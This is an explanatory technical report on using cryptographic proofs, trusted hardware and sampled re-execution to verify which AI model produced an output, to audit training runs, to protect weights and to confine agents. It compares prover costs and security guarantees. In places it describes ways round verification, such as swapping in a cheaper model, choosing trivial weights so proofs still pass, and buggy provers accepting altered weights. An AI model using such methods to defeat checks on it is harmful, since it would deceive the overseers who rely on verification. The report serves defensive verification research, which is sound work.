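# Barriers to using cryptography and computer security for AI safety

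## The techniques, the safety tasks and the three kinds of barrier

Cryptography is the study of how to protect information and computations from people who want to read or change them. Computer security is the wider practice of keeping machines, networks and programs under the control of their rightful operators. Banks, messaging services and governments have depended on both for decades. AI safety researchers, who try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have begun to borrow methods from both fields because most of what outsiders know about an advanced AI model comes from its developer.

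A developer may state that it trained a model with a certain amount of computation, tested it for dangerous abilities, and now serves that same model to customers. Regulators, customers and foreign governments mostly have to take its word. They could check far more if the developer shared the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. But weights are worth a lot of money, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. This has led to interest in methods for checking a claim about a secret without seeing the secret. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes their appeal for an AI treaty between the United States and China: one side runs agreed code on its private data, and the other sees only the result but can be certain that the right code ran on the right data.

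Security researchers usually divide protection into confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (nobody has tampered with the data or the computation) and availability (the system keeps working). In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the overlap between the two fields, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) stress that different tools provide different subsets of these properties. Checking claims about AI tends to require both confidentiality and integrity, for parties with opposed interests. The developer wants its weights kept confidential, while the outsider wants proof that nobody swapped them.

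### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. For hash functions still considered secure, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string. A valid digital signature shows that the holder of a particular private key vouched for a message, though the message may still be false. The signer computes the signature with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

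A commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes data, such as model weights, without revealing it. In the simplest version, a developer hashes its weights together with a long random number and publishes the result. The random number stops outsiders from confirming a guess about the contents, and the hash stops the developer from substituting other weights later. Many systems use a Merkle tree, which splits the data into blocks, hashes each block, and then repeatedly hashes pairs of hashes until one, the root, remains. To show that one block out of a million belongs to a published root, the developer needs to reveal that block and about twenty hashes.

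*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) builds its scheme for checking training runs on commitments of this kind. Before training starts, the trainer would publish one hash that covers the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. This prevents the trainer from changing its account later, but does not show that the account is true. A company can commit to one model and serve another, or commit to a dataset that it never uses. The other techniques are largely meant to show that a company used what it committed to.

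The prover makes a claim about a computation, and the verifier checks it. The threat each poses to the other varies a lot. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes the worst case, in which both are hostile states. In that case, the prover wants to break the rules unnoticed, and the verifier wants to use the inspection to steal weights, code and training data.

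### What each technique does

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secrets behind it. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a public number N that someone claims is a valid key for the long-established cryptosystem RSA. The secret is the pair of prime numbers whose product is N, and the owner can prove that such a pair exists without showing it. Cryptographers call the secret information the witness. For an AI model, the witness includes every intermediate value of the computation, and most proof systems need those values in a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers with exact arithmetic, such as the integers modulo a prime. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that a valid proof certifies only the relation that the prover encoded. If that relation leaves out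 the model's identity, the proof does not show which model ran.

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. According to NIST's *Fully-Homomorphic Encryption (FHE)*, its defining property is that a server can take an encrypted message Enc(m), apply a function f to it in encrypted form, and return a result that decrypts to f(m). The server never sees m, but FHE alone gives the owner of m no evidence that the server applied the agreed f. That evidence requires a further technique, such as a zero-knowledge proof.

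Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a protocol that lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Ganji (2025), in *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, gives the example of a user with private data and a company with a private model. The two exchange scrambled messages, and the user gets the model's answer. She also warns that attackers with physical access to the chip may still extract secrets from an encrypted computation, for instance by measuring signals the chip gives off.

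A trusted execution environment (TEE) relies on hardware. It is an isolated area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement about which software it is running.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or model meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. The proof covers every case the specification describes, but not cases its writers forgot. NIST's *least privilege* entry defines least privilege as restricting the access of users and processes to the minimum that their tasks require. Both techniques relate to the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. A smaller base gives an attacker fewer places to look for flaws, and Cankaya argues that only a very minimal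 one can meet the standard that a treaty between rivals would need.

Another method, which uses hardly any cryptography, is to rerun some of the work and compare the results. Its main technical obstacle is nondeterminism, meaning that rounding and the order of operations cause small differences between runs of the same model on the same input.

### Five safety tasks

In 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance on zero-knowledge proofs, fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), multi-party computation (MPC) and related methods. Schneier on Security's *NCSC Guidance on "Advanced Cryptography"* (2025) highlights its warning that users should start by clearly stating the problem, rather than picking a technique and then looking for a use for it. In AI safety, five problems come up often.

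One safety task is to show which model produced an answer. Customers of a cloud service see only the reply to their question. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that clients have no guarantee that the reply came from the intended model, and that they cannot realistically run a large model themselves to check. The provider might substitute a smaller model to save money. For safety, the worry is that someone could modify a model after testing, so that the test results no longer apply. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting that the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted in May, treats this task as tractable and commercially useful, since developers want to detect tampering by insiders. It also cites a public commitment by the AI company Anthropic to build a prototype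 that would sign a model's outputs so that others can trace them to a specific set of weights.

Auditing secret weights with secret tests is harder because the developer does not want to hand over its model and the auditor does not want to hand over its tests. The tests may contain sensitive or even classified material, and they lose their value if the developer can train the model to pass them. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025), an MIT doctoral thesis, covers part of this task with zero-knowledge proofs that a model with hidden weights reached a stated score on a test.

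A government may also want to check a declared training run. Several laws and proposals single out powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them, and Peigné and colleagues observe that enforcement currently relies on trainers' own reports. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists other properties that inspectors could check now or soon: where the computing hardware is, how its owner divides it between training and running models, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed its own safety procedures. Some proposals add a network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the traffic between machines for later checking, so that the verifier has at least one record that the trainer did not write.

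The remaining two tasks are closer to ordinary security work. Protecting weights means preventing theft by outside hackers, insiders or intelligence services. Confining agents means limiting what AI systems can do when they act on their own with access to files, programs and the internet. Allen and colleagues argue that developers have mostly tried to secure the model itself, by training it to refuse bad requests or by filtering its inputs and outputs, and that this will be inadequate as agents gain autonomy and access to infrastructure. Limits in the surrounding system would hold even when the model misbehaves. Under South's proposal, which also relies on the surrounding system, users would grant an agent specific, restricted permissions through extensions of the login standards that websites already use.

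| Technique | Safety tasks it could serve | Whom or what one must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed commitments | Fixing the weights, data or records that a later audit will examine | The signer's honesty about what the data are |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Showing which model answered; proving a test score; checking a training run | The cryptographic assumptions, the proof software and the encoding of the claim |
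| Re-running a sample | Showing which model answered; checking a training run | Whoever re-runs the work, and the completeness of the records |
| FHE | Putting secret tests or questions to a model that stays with its owner | The owner, to use the agreed model |
| MPC | Auditing secret weights with secret tests | The parties, not to collude or cheat beyond what the protocol tolerates |
| TEEs with attestation | Showing which model answered; secret audits; protecting weights | The chip maker, its keys and the physical security of the machine |
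| Formal verification | Removing flaws from the software that guards weights or confines agents | The specification, and every component outside the proof |
| Least privilege | Protecting weights; confining agents | The system that enforces the permissions, and the people who set them |

Every row leaves something to trust, and whether that is acceptable depends on who has to trust it. A hospital that rents an AI service may be content to rely on a large chip maker. Cankaya thinks rival states will not be, since they would have to believe that a commercial vendor could withstand both its own government and foreign ones. Xia and colleagues favour zero-knowledge proofs because anyone can check them and they do not depend on trusted hardware. They concede that the obstacle is the amount of computation the prover must do.

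### Computing cost, engineering difficulty and adoption

Three kinds of barrier keep these techniques out of routine use. The first is computing overhead, the extra time, memory, hardware or electricity that a protected computation needs. The second is engineering difficulty, the work of making a technique fit real AI systems, which run across thousands of chips, change every few weeks and rarely produce exactly the same numbers twice. The third is adoption, because even when a method works with acceptable overhead, someone has to want it, pay for it and accept its inconveniences. The OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025) touches on all three. It finds that utility, efficiency and usability remain hard to balance even when developers combine several techniques, and it suggests that governments encourage uptake through guidance, supervised trials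 and research funding.

Distinguishing the barriers is useful because they call for different remedies. A faster chip doesn't help if nobody has asked for the method, and a proof that is too large to fit into memory will still be too large if the law requires it.

Overhead is the extra cost of a protected computation over the plain one. Authors give it as a multiple or as a percentage:

overhead as a multiple = cost of the protected computation ÷ cost of the plain computation

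overhead as a percentage = (multiple − 1) × 100

An overhead of 5 percent is a multiple of 1.05, and a multiple of 2 is an overhead of 100 percent. The figure means little unless the reader knows whether it measures time, memory, throughput or money, and who bears the overhead. The overhead can vary widely depending on both, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a company's model answers a question in 1 second of processor time. The company first commits to the model's weights, which takes 3,600 seconds and happens once. Each proof then takes 1,000 seconds to produce, and a customer can check it in 0.1 seconds, a tenth of the time the model took to answer. If the company proves every answer, each one takes 1,001 seconds instead of 1, not counting the commitment. The commitment adds 360 seconds per answer if the model gives ten answers, and 0.0036 seconds per answer if it gives a million.

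Now suppose the company commits to all of a million answers but proves only a random one in every 10,000. It produces 100 proofs, which take 100,000 seconds, compared with 1,000,000 seconds to compute the answers. Including the setup, and ignoring the short time needed to hash the answers, the overhead is about 10.4 percent. So a 0.1-second check, a thousandfold slowdown and a 10 percent overhead are all accurate descriptions of the same proof system. But proving only a sample gives a weaker guarantee, because the sample would probably miss a single false answer.

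People who want verification have set limits on how much overhead it should add. For the training of the most advanced models, Peigné and colleagues ask for "Single-digit-percent overhead, not factor-of-two", because they think anything more would not be economically rational at that scale. On a $100 million training run, this means less than $10 million. The limit covers what the trainer spends during the run on tasks such as computing commitments. It excludes the cost of generating the proofs, so the total would be higher.

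Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on a verification system that costs less than 10 percent of the price of the hardware it inspects, and ideally less than 1 percent. A cheap device that slowed every training run by a third could meet this ceiling and still far exceed the other one. He also requires that installation take weeks or months, not years, and that the equipment not make the data centre easier to steal from. Both ceilings are their authors' judgements of what companies and governments would accept, not findings about what any of them has agreed to. Cankaya thinks much larger costs would be sensible if they averted a catastrophe.

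## Zero-knowledge proofs of what a model computed

A zero-knowledge proof can tie a reply to a committed set of weights without relying on a chip maker, but producing the proof takes a lot of extra computation. In late 2026, the fastest provers with public code need roughly 40 to 95 times as much time on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, as the plain computation does. Two years earlier, the multiple was in the hundreds or thousands. The overhead is still far above the 10 percent or less that Cankaya and Peigné and colleagues consider acceptable for verification.

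A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one forward pass, it turns the tokens into lists of numbers, passes them through dozens of layers, and produces a score for every possible next token. Most of the work in each layer is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, by matrices of weights. Between these multiplications, the model applies a few functions that are not simple sums and products. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive fractions that add up to 1, and activation functions transform individual values. To prove that a forward pass was computed correctly, the prover has to rewrite the whole computation as exact equations, prove that the equations hold, and show that they use the committed weights.

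### Exact integers in a finite field

AI chips calculate in floating point, a form of scientific notation with few digits, so running the same computation twice can give slightly different results, which can change the next token. A proof needs a statement that is either true or false, so the prover first quantises the model, replacing its fractions with integers. With a scale of 1/128, for example, a weight of 0.37 becomes 47, because 47/128 is about 0.367.

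*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes an open-source prover that feeds 8-bit integers into the matrix products and passes 24-bit integers between layers. The prover fixes every rounding rule and makes any random choice of token using a seed that the client helped to set, so a given prompt and seed have exactly one correct reply.

These integers must next be mapped into a finite field, in this case the integers modulo a prime p, where results that are too large wrap around. Modulo 97, for example, 10 × 10 equals 3, so a dishonest prover could pass off 3 as the product of 10 and 10. Earlier systems such as zkLLM avoid this with primes about 255 bits long, which are large enough for any number a model could produce but make every multiplication slow. Sable uses a 31-bit prime, p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, whose elements fit into one machine word. That leaves little room, since a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit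 integers can reach 2²⁹. Solberg therefore attaches bounds to every operation and proves that no value can wrap, whether the prover is honest or dishonest.

The integer model's outputs differ slightly from the original's. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, ranks the same token first as the 16-bit original does at 86.3 percent of positions in a standard collection of text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3 percent higher. The loss looks smaller on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, where two newer Qwen3 models stay within 1.7 percentage points of their originals. A valid proof covers only the integer version, so a provider who wants to prove its replies has to serve that version to customers.

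### Matrix products by sumcheck

Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum of products. The sumcheck protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, lets a verifier check such a sum without adding up the terms. Checking a sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n short rounds (Xia et al.). In each round, the prover sends a small polynomial and the verifier replies with a random number, called a challenge.

A small example shows all the steps. Take the function

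g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2·x₁·x₂ (modulo 97)

and let each variable be 0 or 1. The four values are g(0,0) = 0, g(0,1) = 0, g(1,0) = 1 and g(1,1) = 3. The prover claims that they add up to 4.

1. The prover sums over x₂ only, leaves x₁ free, and sends s₁(X) = g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 4X. The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 0 + 4 = 4. It then picks the challenge 5 and computes s₁(5) = 20. The claim is now that g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 20.
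2. The prover sends s₂(X) = g(5,X) = 5 + 10X. The verifier checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 5 + 15 = 20, picks the challenge 7, and computes s₂(7) = 75.
3. The verifier evaluates the original function once, at the point (5, 7). It gets 5 + 2·5·7 = 75, which matches, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed a sum of 10. It could send 10X in the first round, which passes the check because 0 + 10 = 10. The challenge 5 turns this into a claim of 50, when the true value is 20. To defend 50, the prover could send 5 + 40X, since 5 + 45 = 50. The challenge 7 then gives 285, which is 91 modulo 97. The verifier gets 75 when it evaluates g itself, so it rejects the claim.

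The false claim survives only if a challenge happens to land where the prover's false polynomial and the true one agree. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the prover has at most 1 chance in 97 per round, and at most 2 in 97 overall. In general, if the function has n variables and degree at most d in each, and the verifier draws challenges from a field F with |F| elements, then

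probability that a false sum passes ≤ n·d / |F|

An error probability of 2 in 97 is too high for practical use, so real provers use much larger fields for the challenges. Sable keeps the model's values in its 31-bit field but draws the sumcheck challenges from an extension of that field with about 2¹²⁴ elements. To check a product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the verifier picks a random combination of the entries and runs one sumcheck with n = 12 and d = 2. The bound on the error is then 24/2¹²⁴, or about 1 in 10³⁶. Solberg puts the error for the complete proof at 2⁻¹⁰³. This figure includes the security added by a small computational puzzle that a cheating prover would have to solve again for every attempt.

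Multiplying those two matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the verifier only has to handle twelve short polynomials. The prover still has to compute the product and then go through the data again to produce the proof. In practice, the prover computes each challenge itself as a hash of everything it has written so far, so the two parties don't need to exchange messages. Hashing stops the prover from choosing convenient challenges and lets anyone check the finished proof later.

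### Softmax and activations by table lookup

Exponentials and square roots take many additions and multiplications to express. Provers avoid this by fixing a table of all valid input–output pairs and proving that every pair in the computation appears in the table. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 rows. The table for the exponential in softmax covers inputs from −8 to 8, in steps of about 0.00024. Wang found that using the tables changed models' perplexity by less than 0.0001.

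One forward pass can involve billions of lookups, so the proof needs a shortcut here too. Sable uses LogUp, which compares two sums of fractions at a random challenge α. The first sum has a term 1/(α − v) for each lookup of a value v. The second has a term m/(α − t) for each table row t, where m is the number of times the computation used that row. Suppose the table holds 0, 1 and 4, and the computation looked up 1, 4 and 4. Both sums are then 1/(α − 1) + 2/(α − 4). If the computation had also looked up 3, which isn't in the table, the first sum would contain 1/(α − 3), the second would have no matching term, and the sums would differ for almost every α.

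This argument has a loophole in a small field. If a dishonest prover looks up the same false value p times, its terms add up to p/(α − v), which is zero modulo p, so the false value disappears from the sum. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, far less than the roughly 700 billion lookups needed for a 16,384-token text on Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg closes the loophole by splitting the lookups into chunks of at most 2³⁰, each with its own count.

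### Committing to the weights and opening the commitment

In the worked example, the verifier knew g and could evaluate it at (5, 7), but it cannot do this for a model with secret weights. After the sumchecks, the verifier still has to check claims such as "the polynomial that encodes this weight matrix takes the value 75 at this random point". The prover supports each claim by opening its commitment, which means proving that the stated value is consistent with the fingerprint it published before anyone asked a question. The prover also has to commit to the intermediate values of each pass, so that it cannot change them after seeing the challenges.

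Commitments fall into two main families. One computes the fingerprint as a weighted sum of millions of points on an elliptic curve. The other encodes the data so that any change alters many positions, builds a Merkle tree of hashes over the result, and reveals a few positions that the challenges select. Xia and colleagues used both to prove the computation of the same transformer block, one layer of a language model. The hash-based version made the proof about seven times larger but cut the proving time by a third. The researchers caution that the two versions also used different fields, so the commitment may not explain the whole difference.

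Sable is not zero-knowledge, because the openings in its proofs reveal some values computed from the weights. Solberg estimates that someone who collected about 20,000 proofs could recover a closed model's weights. For now, he recommends Sable for open-weight models, where the weights are public and a proof only has to show that the provider used them.

### Four sources of cost

Xia and colleagues attribute the prover's slowness to field arithmetic, the size of the witness, commitments, and data movement.

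AI chips owe their speed to circuits that multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but field elements in elliptic-curve systems are about 256 bits wide. A chip that works in 32-bit pieces has to split each element into eight, so multiplying two elements by long multiplication takes 64 small multiplications, before any reduction modulo the prime. Until very recently, provers also did not use the tensor cores, the GPU circuits built for matrix products. Smaller fields help a lot, which is why Sable includes elaborate measures to deal with wrap-around.

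An ordinary run can discard each layer's values soon after the next layer has used them, but the witness has to include them all, along with every lookup. For Sable's 16,384-token text, the witness contains about 600 billion committed field elements. At four bytes each, they would take up 2.4 terabytes, compared with about 64 gigabytes for the original model's weights.

To commit to this data, the prover must encode and hash all of it or multiply curve points by it. Xia and colleagues cite a measurement in which committing to about 1.1 gigabytes of data and proving one claim about it took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor. Moving data adds more time, because a witness that doesn't fit into GPU memory has to be sent to the host machine's memory or disk and brought back when the prover opens the commitments. Sable avoids some of this movement by computing the witness twice, one layer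 at a time, rather than storing it.

### Which costs matter in practice

To find out which source matters most, Xia and colleagues ran six public provers on AI workloads and timed seven cryptographic kernels, the basic operations, such as hashing and sumcheck rounds, that take up most of a prover's time. They used Nvidia A100 data-centre GPUs, with 40 GB of memory on one server and 80 GB on another, and ran provers without GPU support on CPUs. They sorted each prover's time into eight categories. Most figures are medians of three runs after a warm-up, but some of the longest configurations ran only once.

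No single type of operation dominated proving time in every case. With zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model, opening commitments took the largest share at 1,024 tokens, 35.9 percent. At 2,048 tokens, generating the witness overtook it, with 44 percent. In Expander, another prover, the sumchecks took 80 to 85 percent of the time and the commitments almost none, while in a third, ZKTorch, the commitments took 56 percent. A chip that made one of these operations instantaneous would therefore speed up some provers greatly and others hardly at all.

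Proving takes longer for longer texts, but some steps take a fixed time. In one prover for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, opening the fixed weights of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 tokens or 2,048. Opening the intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds over the same range. Provers can use longer texts to spread the fixed time over more tokens.

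Some proofs could not run because they needed too much memory, but moving data never took more than 8 percent of the proving time where the researchers could measure it. Proving one fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model needed at least 45 gigabytes, so it did not fit on the 40-gigabyte card. It took 327 seconds on the 80-gigabyte card. DeepProve, a prover from the company Lagrange Labs, needed 260 gigabytes of host memory for a model with only 0.27 billion parameters and a text of 1,024 tokens. It failed on a 7-billion-parameter model in every configuration the researchers tried.

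Xia and colleagues applied four software improvements to zkLLM in sequence, including a faster algorithm for the curve arithmetic and keeping data on the GPU instead of the disk. The time to prove one layer fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds, because slowdowns in some places cancelled gains in others. They tested one sequence of changes on one prover, and they say the result sets no limit on what better software could do. They also found that this version of the code did not tie the weight values to the claim. Someone could alter the weights without making the proof fail, so a passing proof would not have shown which model ran.

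Proving one layer with zkLLM took 341 times as long as running the same computation in ordinary software on the same GPU at 1,024 tokens, and 249 times as long at 2,048 tokens. These provers were mostly designed between 2024 and early 2026. Xia and colleagues found no hash-based prover that could handle a large language model from end to end, but two such provers appeared the same month.

### How the accounting changes the headline

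Published prover speeds differ by a factor of more than 50, partly because their developers count different things. zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported taking 803 seconds on one A100 to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. A model generates a reply one token at a time, with one forward pass per token. Proving 2,000 such passes separately, at 803 seconds each, would take about 18.6 days. This somewhat overstates the time, because the early passes cover less text.

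The same prover can be used in a much faster way. Once the reply exists, the prover can run the whole text through the model in a single pass, because a forward pass produces scores for the next token at every position. The proof then has to show that each token in the reply follows from those scores. Proving one 2,048-token pass takes 803 seconds, or 0.39 seconds per token, not counting the small extra check on each token. The earlier estimate, for the same prover and hardware, was about 2,000 times as high.

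*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses the method that takes less computation. It reports proving 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and 86 for Gemma 3, with 270 million, both on ordinary server processors. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds, and spreading the proving over several machines raises the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute. Xia and colleagues independently repeated part of this result, which is unusual in this field. They ran the Gemma model on 512-token texts and got 57 tokens a minute, compared with the 64 reported in *DeepProve* for the same setting.

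A prover looks slower per token on short texts. Xia and colleagues found that doubling the text from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens raised zkLLM's proving time by only 42 percent. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves a GPT-2 forward pass in under 25 seconds, 185 and 279 times faster than two earlier systems. Xia and colleagues infer from the matrix sizes that this pass covered 32 tokens, which gives 0.68 seconds per token. Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token. If so, the 0.68-second figure is too low.

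Some reported proving times are projections. NanoZK proves each layer separately and links the proofs with hashes, so many machines can work in parallel. On one processor with 64 gigabytes of memory, Wang measured complete layers up to a width of 128, meaning that each token is a list of 128 numbers. Such a layer took 94 seconds to prove, and the machine ran out of memory at a width of 256. For GPT-2's width of 768, Wang estimated 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, or about 14 minutes for all twelve layers in turn, by extrapolating the growth in proving time and assuming a speed-up from the GPU.

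### Attestable's claim

In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models. On 11 August, the Israeli start-up Attestable announced that it had solved the problem. According to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*, three mathematicians founded the company in 2025, and TLV Partners and Altimeter Capital led its first funding round.

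Attestable's technical post was more careful than its announcement. The details here come from *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an analysis by the IT company noze that quotes the post at length. Attestable ran Gemma 4 31B, a 31-billion-parameter model, on one Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU. It reported 53 tokens a second on a single text of 16,000 tokens, and 77 on a batch of four texts of 4,000 tokens each. The proofs were 4.35 to 7.92 mebibytes, and an ordinary processor could check them in 157 to 648 milliseconds. Attestable called these "alpha results" and said that the system was limited to 16,000 tokens and computed matrix products in 8-bit integers rather than floating point.

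At 0.019 seconds a token, this would be about 20 times faster than zkLLM on a model more than twice as large, though on a newer GPU. But nobody outside the company could check the speed. The post did not name the proof system or give the total proving time, the memory the prover needed, or a security analysis. Attestable claimed 100 bits of security, roughly a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance that a false proof passes, but did not give the parameters needed to confirm it. It had also released no code by the time noze wrote. A developer can easily make a prover faster by having it check less, so a reported speed is weak evidence without a security analysis.

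### The open provers of November 2026

On 2 November, Anthropic released FlashProve, the prototype it had promised. Its developers include academic cryptographers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests uses in consumer products, internal security, and checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The test model, Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, here about 17 billion parameters.

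Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and a verifier without a GPU can check it in about 17 seconds. The prover takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and the commitment lasts for about 16 million requests. FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running models, across all runs, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

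The figure of 110 tokens a second again depends on what one counts. Solberg, whose own prover competes with FlashProve, points out that by default each proof covers a 1,024-token window but checks only one new token, the model's top choice after that window. Checking every token of a reply this way would take about 9 seconds of GPU time per token. FlashProve can also check all the tokens of a stored reply, but against a looser criterion than the model's top choice. The speed applies to batches of 24 windows, so a single customer would wait three to four minutes for a proof.

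Sable, which appeared the same month, proves whole replies, including the random choices and the point at which the reply stops. On one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, it proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, which is 41 to 50 times as long as the integer model takes to compute them. Solberg estimates that such a proof costs 6.4 cents. The proof is about 135 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check.

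| Prover | Model | Hardware | Length of text in tokens | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 2,048 | 0.39 |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | Server processor | 32 (inferred) | 0.68 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2; Gemma 3 270M | Server processors | 512 in the repeated test | 0.34; 0.70 at best |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 | 16,000; four of 4,000 | 0.019; 0.013 |
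| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 17 billion parameters active | One H100 | 24 windows of 1,024 | 0.009 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384; four of 4,096 | 0.024; 0.015 |

The developers reported all these speeds themselves, and the systems can't be ranked by them because the models, the hardware and the strength of the guarantee differ. Attestable and Sable are the closest to a fair comparison because their models and text lengths are so similar. Sable reaches about 41 tokens a second on the long text and 65 on the batch, roughly four-fifths of what Attestable claimed on each. This makes Attestable's speed plausible but doesn't confirm it, because Sable skips the work of hiding the weights and Attestable's security remains unexamined. In November, Anthropic's technical report still listed Attestable's code as unpublished, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema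 que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

### What a valid proof leaves open

The new provers have removed much of the doubt about whether anyone can prove a large model's output. An auditor can check whether the served model is the tested one without a proof of every reply. At FlashProve's overhead of 72 times, proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7 percent to the provider's GPU time. At that rate, an auditor who chose randomly among a million replies would almost certainly catch a provider that used another model for 1 percent of them. The provider would also have to serve every reply from the integer model, because it couldn't know in advance which ones the auditor would pick. Statistical checks of inference take far less computation still and work on ordinary floating-point models, but they give a weaker guarantee.

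FlashProve handles only mixture-of-experts models and texts of up to 1,024 tokens, and it requires the model to always choose its top-ranked token. Commercial services handle far longer texts and usually choose tokens with some randomness. The integer model is probably the largest remaining engineering barrier. The top choice of FlashProve's integer version differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of text and 9.4 percent in another. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, claims to avoid the integer model by proving that each floating-point operation stayed within agreed rounding limits. In tests on five models, the method wrongly rejected none of about 3.8 million honest pieces of computation. This is encouraging, but the tests covered only whether honest work passes, and the paper is an unreviewed preprint by a single independent researcher.

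Implementation errors are another concern. The zkLLM code, for example, accepted altered weights. FlashProve includes a machine-checked proof that its protocol is sound and a slow reference verifier that accepts only what the proof covers. Help Net Security notes that the fast verifier has agreed with the slow one on every test, but that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formal proof and the running code match exactly. FlashProve keeps the model's weights secret but not its architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes to produce could leak information about the weights.

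Even a flawless proof shows only that the committed weights produced the reply. Xia and colleagues describe an attack by Gong, Liu and Li, in which a provider publishes a model of the advertised size but chooses weights that make most of the computation trivial. The provider can then run a much smaller model, and every proof still passes. To rule this out, a verifier must learn something about the committed weights, for instance by having an evaluator test the model behind the same commitment.

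## Cheaper checks that re-run a sample of the work

A verifier who has a copy of the model can check a reply by running the model again and comparing the results. Repeating every reply would take a lot of computation, so most schemes check a random sample. The provider first commits to its records, for instance by publishing the root of a Merkle tree over the prompts, the replies and sometimes the model's intermediate values. The verifier then picks some records at random. The provider reveals them and proves that they match the commitment, and the verifier recomputes them.

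Checking a reply takes less computation than producing it, because the verifier can put the finished text through the model in a single pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) reports that a GPU often processes three to five times as many tokens per second this way. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu et al., 2025), which describes a protocol for networks of independent GPU owners, puts the verifier's work at about 1 percent of the time it took to generate the reply. The *DiFR* figure is safer for planning, because a busy server generates many replies at once and spends less GPU time on each than its generation time suggests. If checking a reply takes a fifth to a third of the computation used to generate it, re-running one reply in a hundred adds 0.2 to 0.33 percent to the total.

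### The chance of catching a cheat

Suppose that a fraction f of the replies are false and the verifier checks k replies chosen at random. Each check misses the cheating with probability 1 − f, and all k checks miss it with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. So

chance of catching at least one false reply = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If f is 1 percent and k is 300, the chance that the verifier finds no false reply is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so it catches the provider about 95 percent of the time. This chance doesn't depend on the total number of replies, so 300 checks work as well for a billion replies as for a hundred thousand. But the verifier needs about 3/f checks for a 95 percent chance of catching the provider, which means 30,000 checks if one reply in 10,000 is false. If only one of a million replies is false, the chance of catching it equals the share of replies that the verifier checks. Sampling therefore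 works well against a provider that routinely serves a cheaper model, but badly against one that needs to cheat only once.

A modest chance of detection may still deter a provider that has something to lose. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding et al., 2025) gives the condition for deterrence as (1 − p)·G < p·L, where p is the chance of detection, G the gain from cheating and L the penalty. With p at 5 percent, the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain. A penalty that large may be realistic for a company cheating to save money on GPUs, but much less so for a state breaking a treaty.

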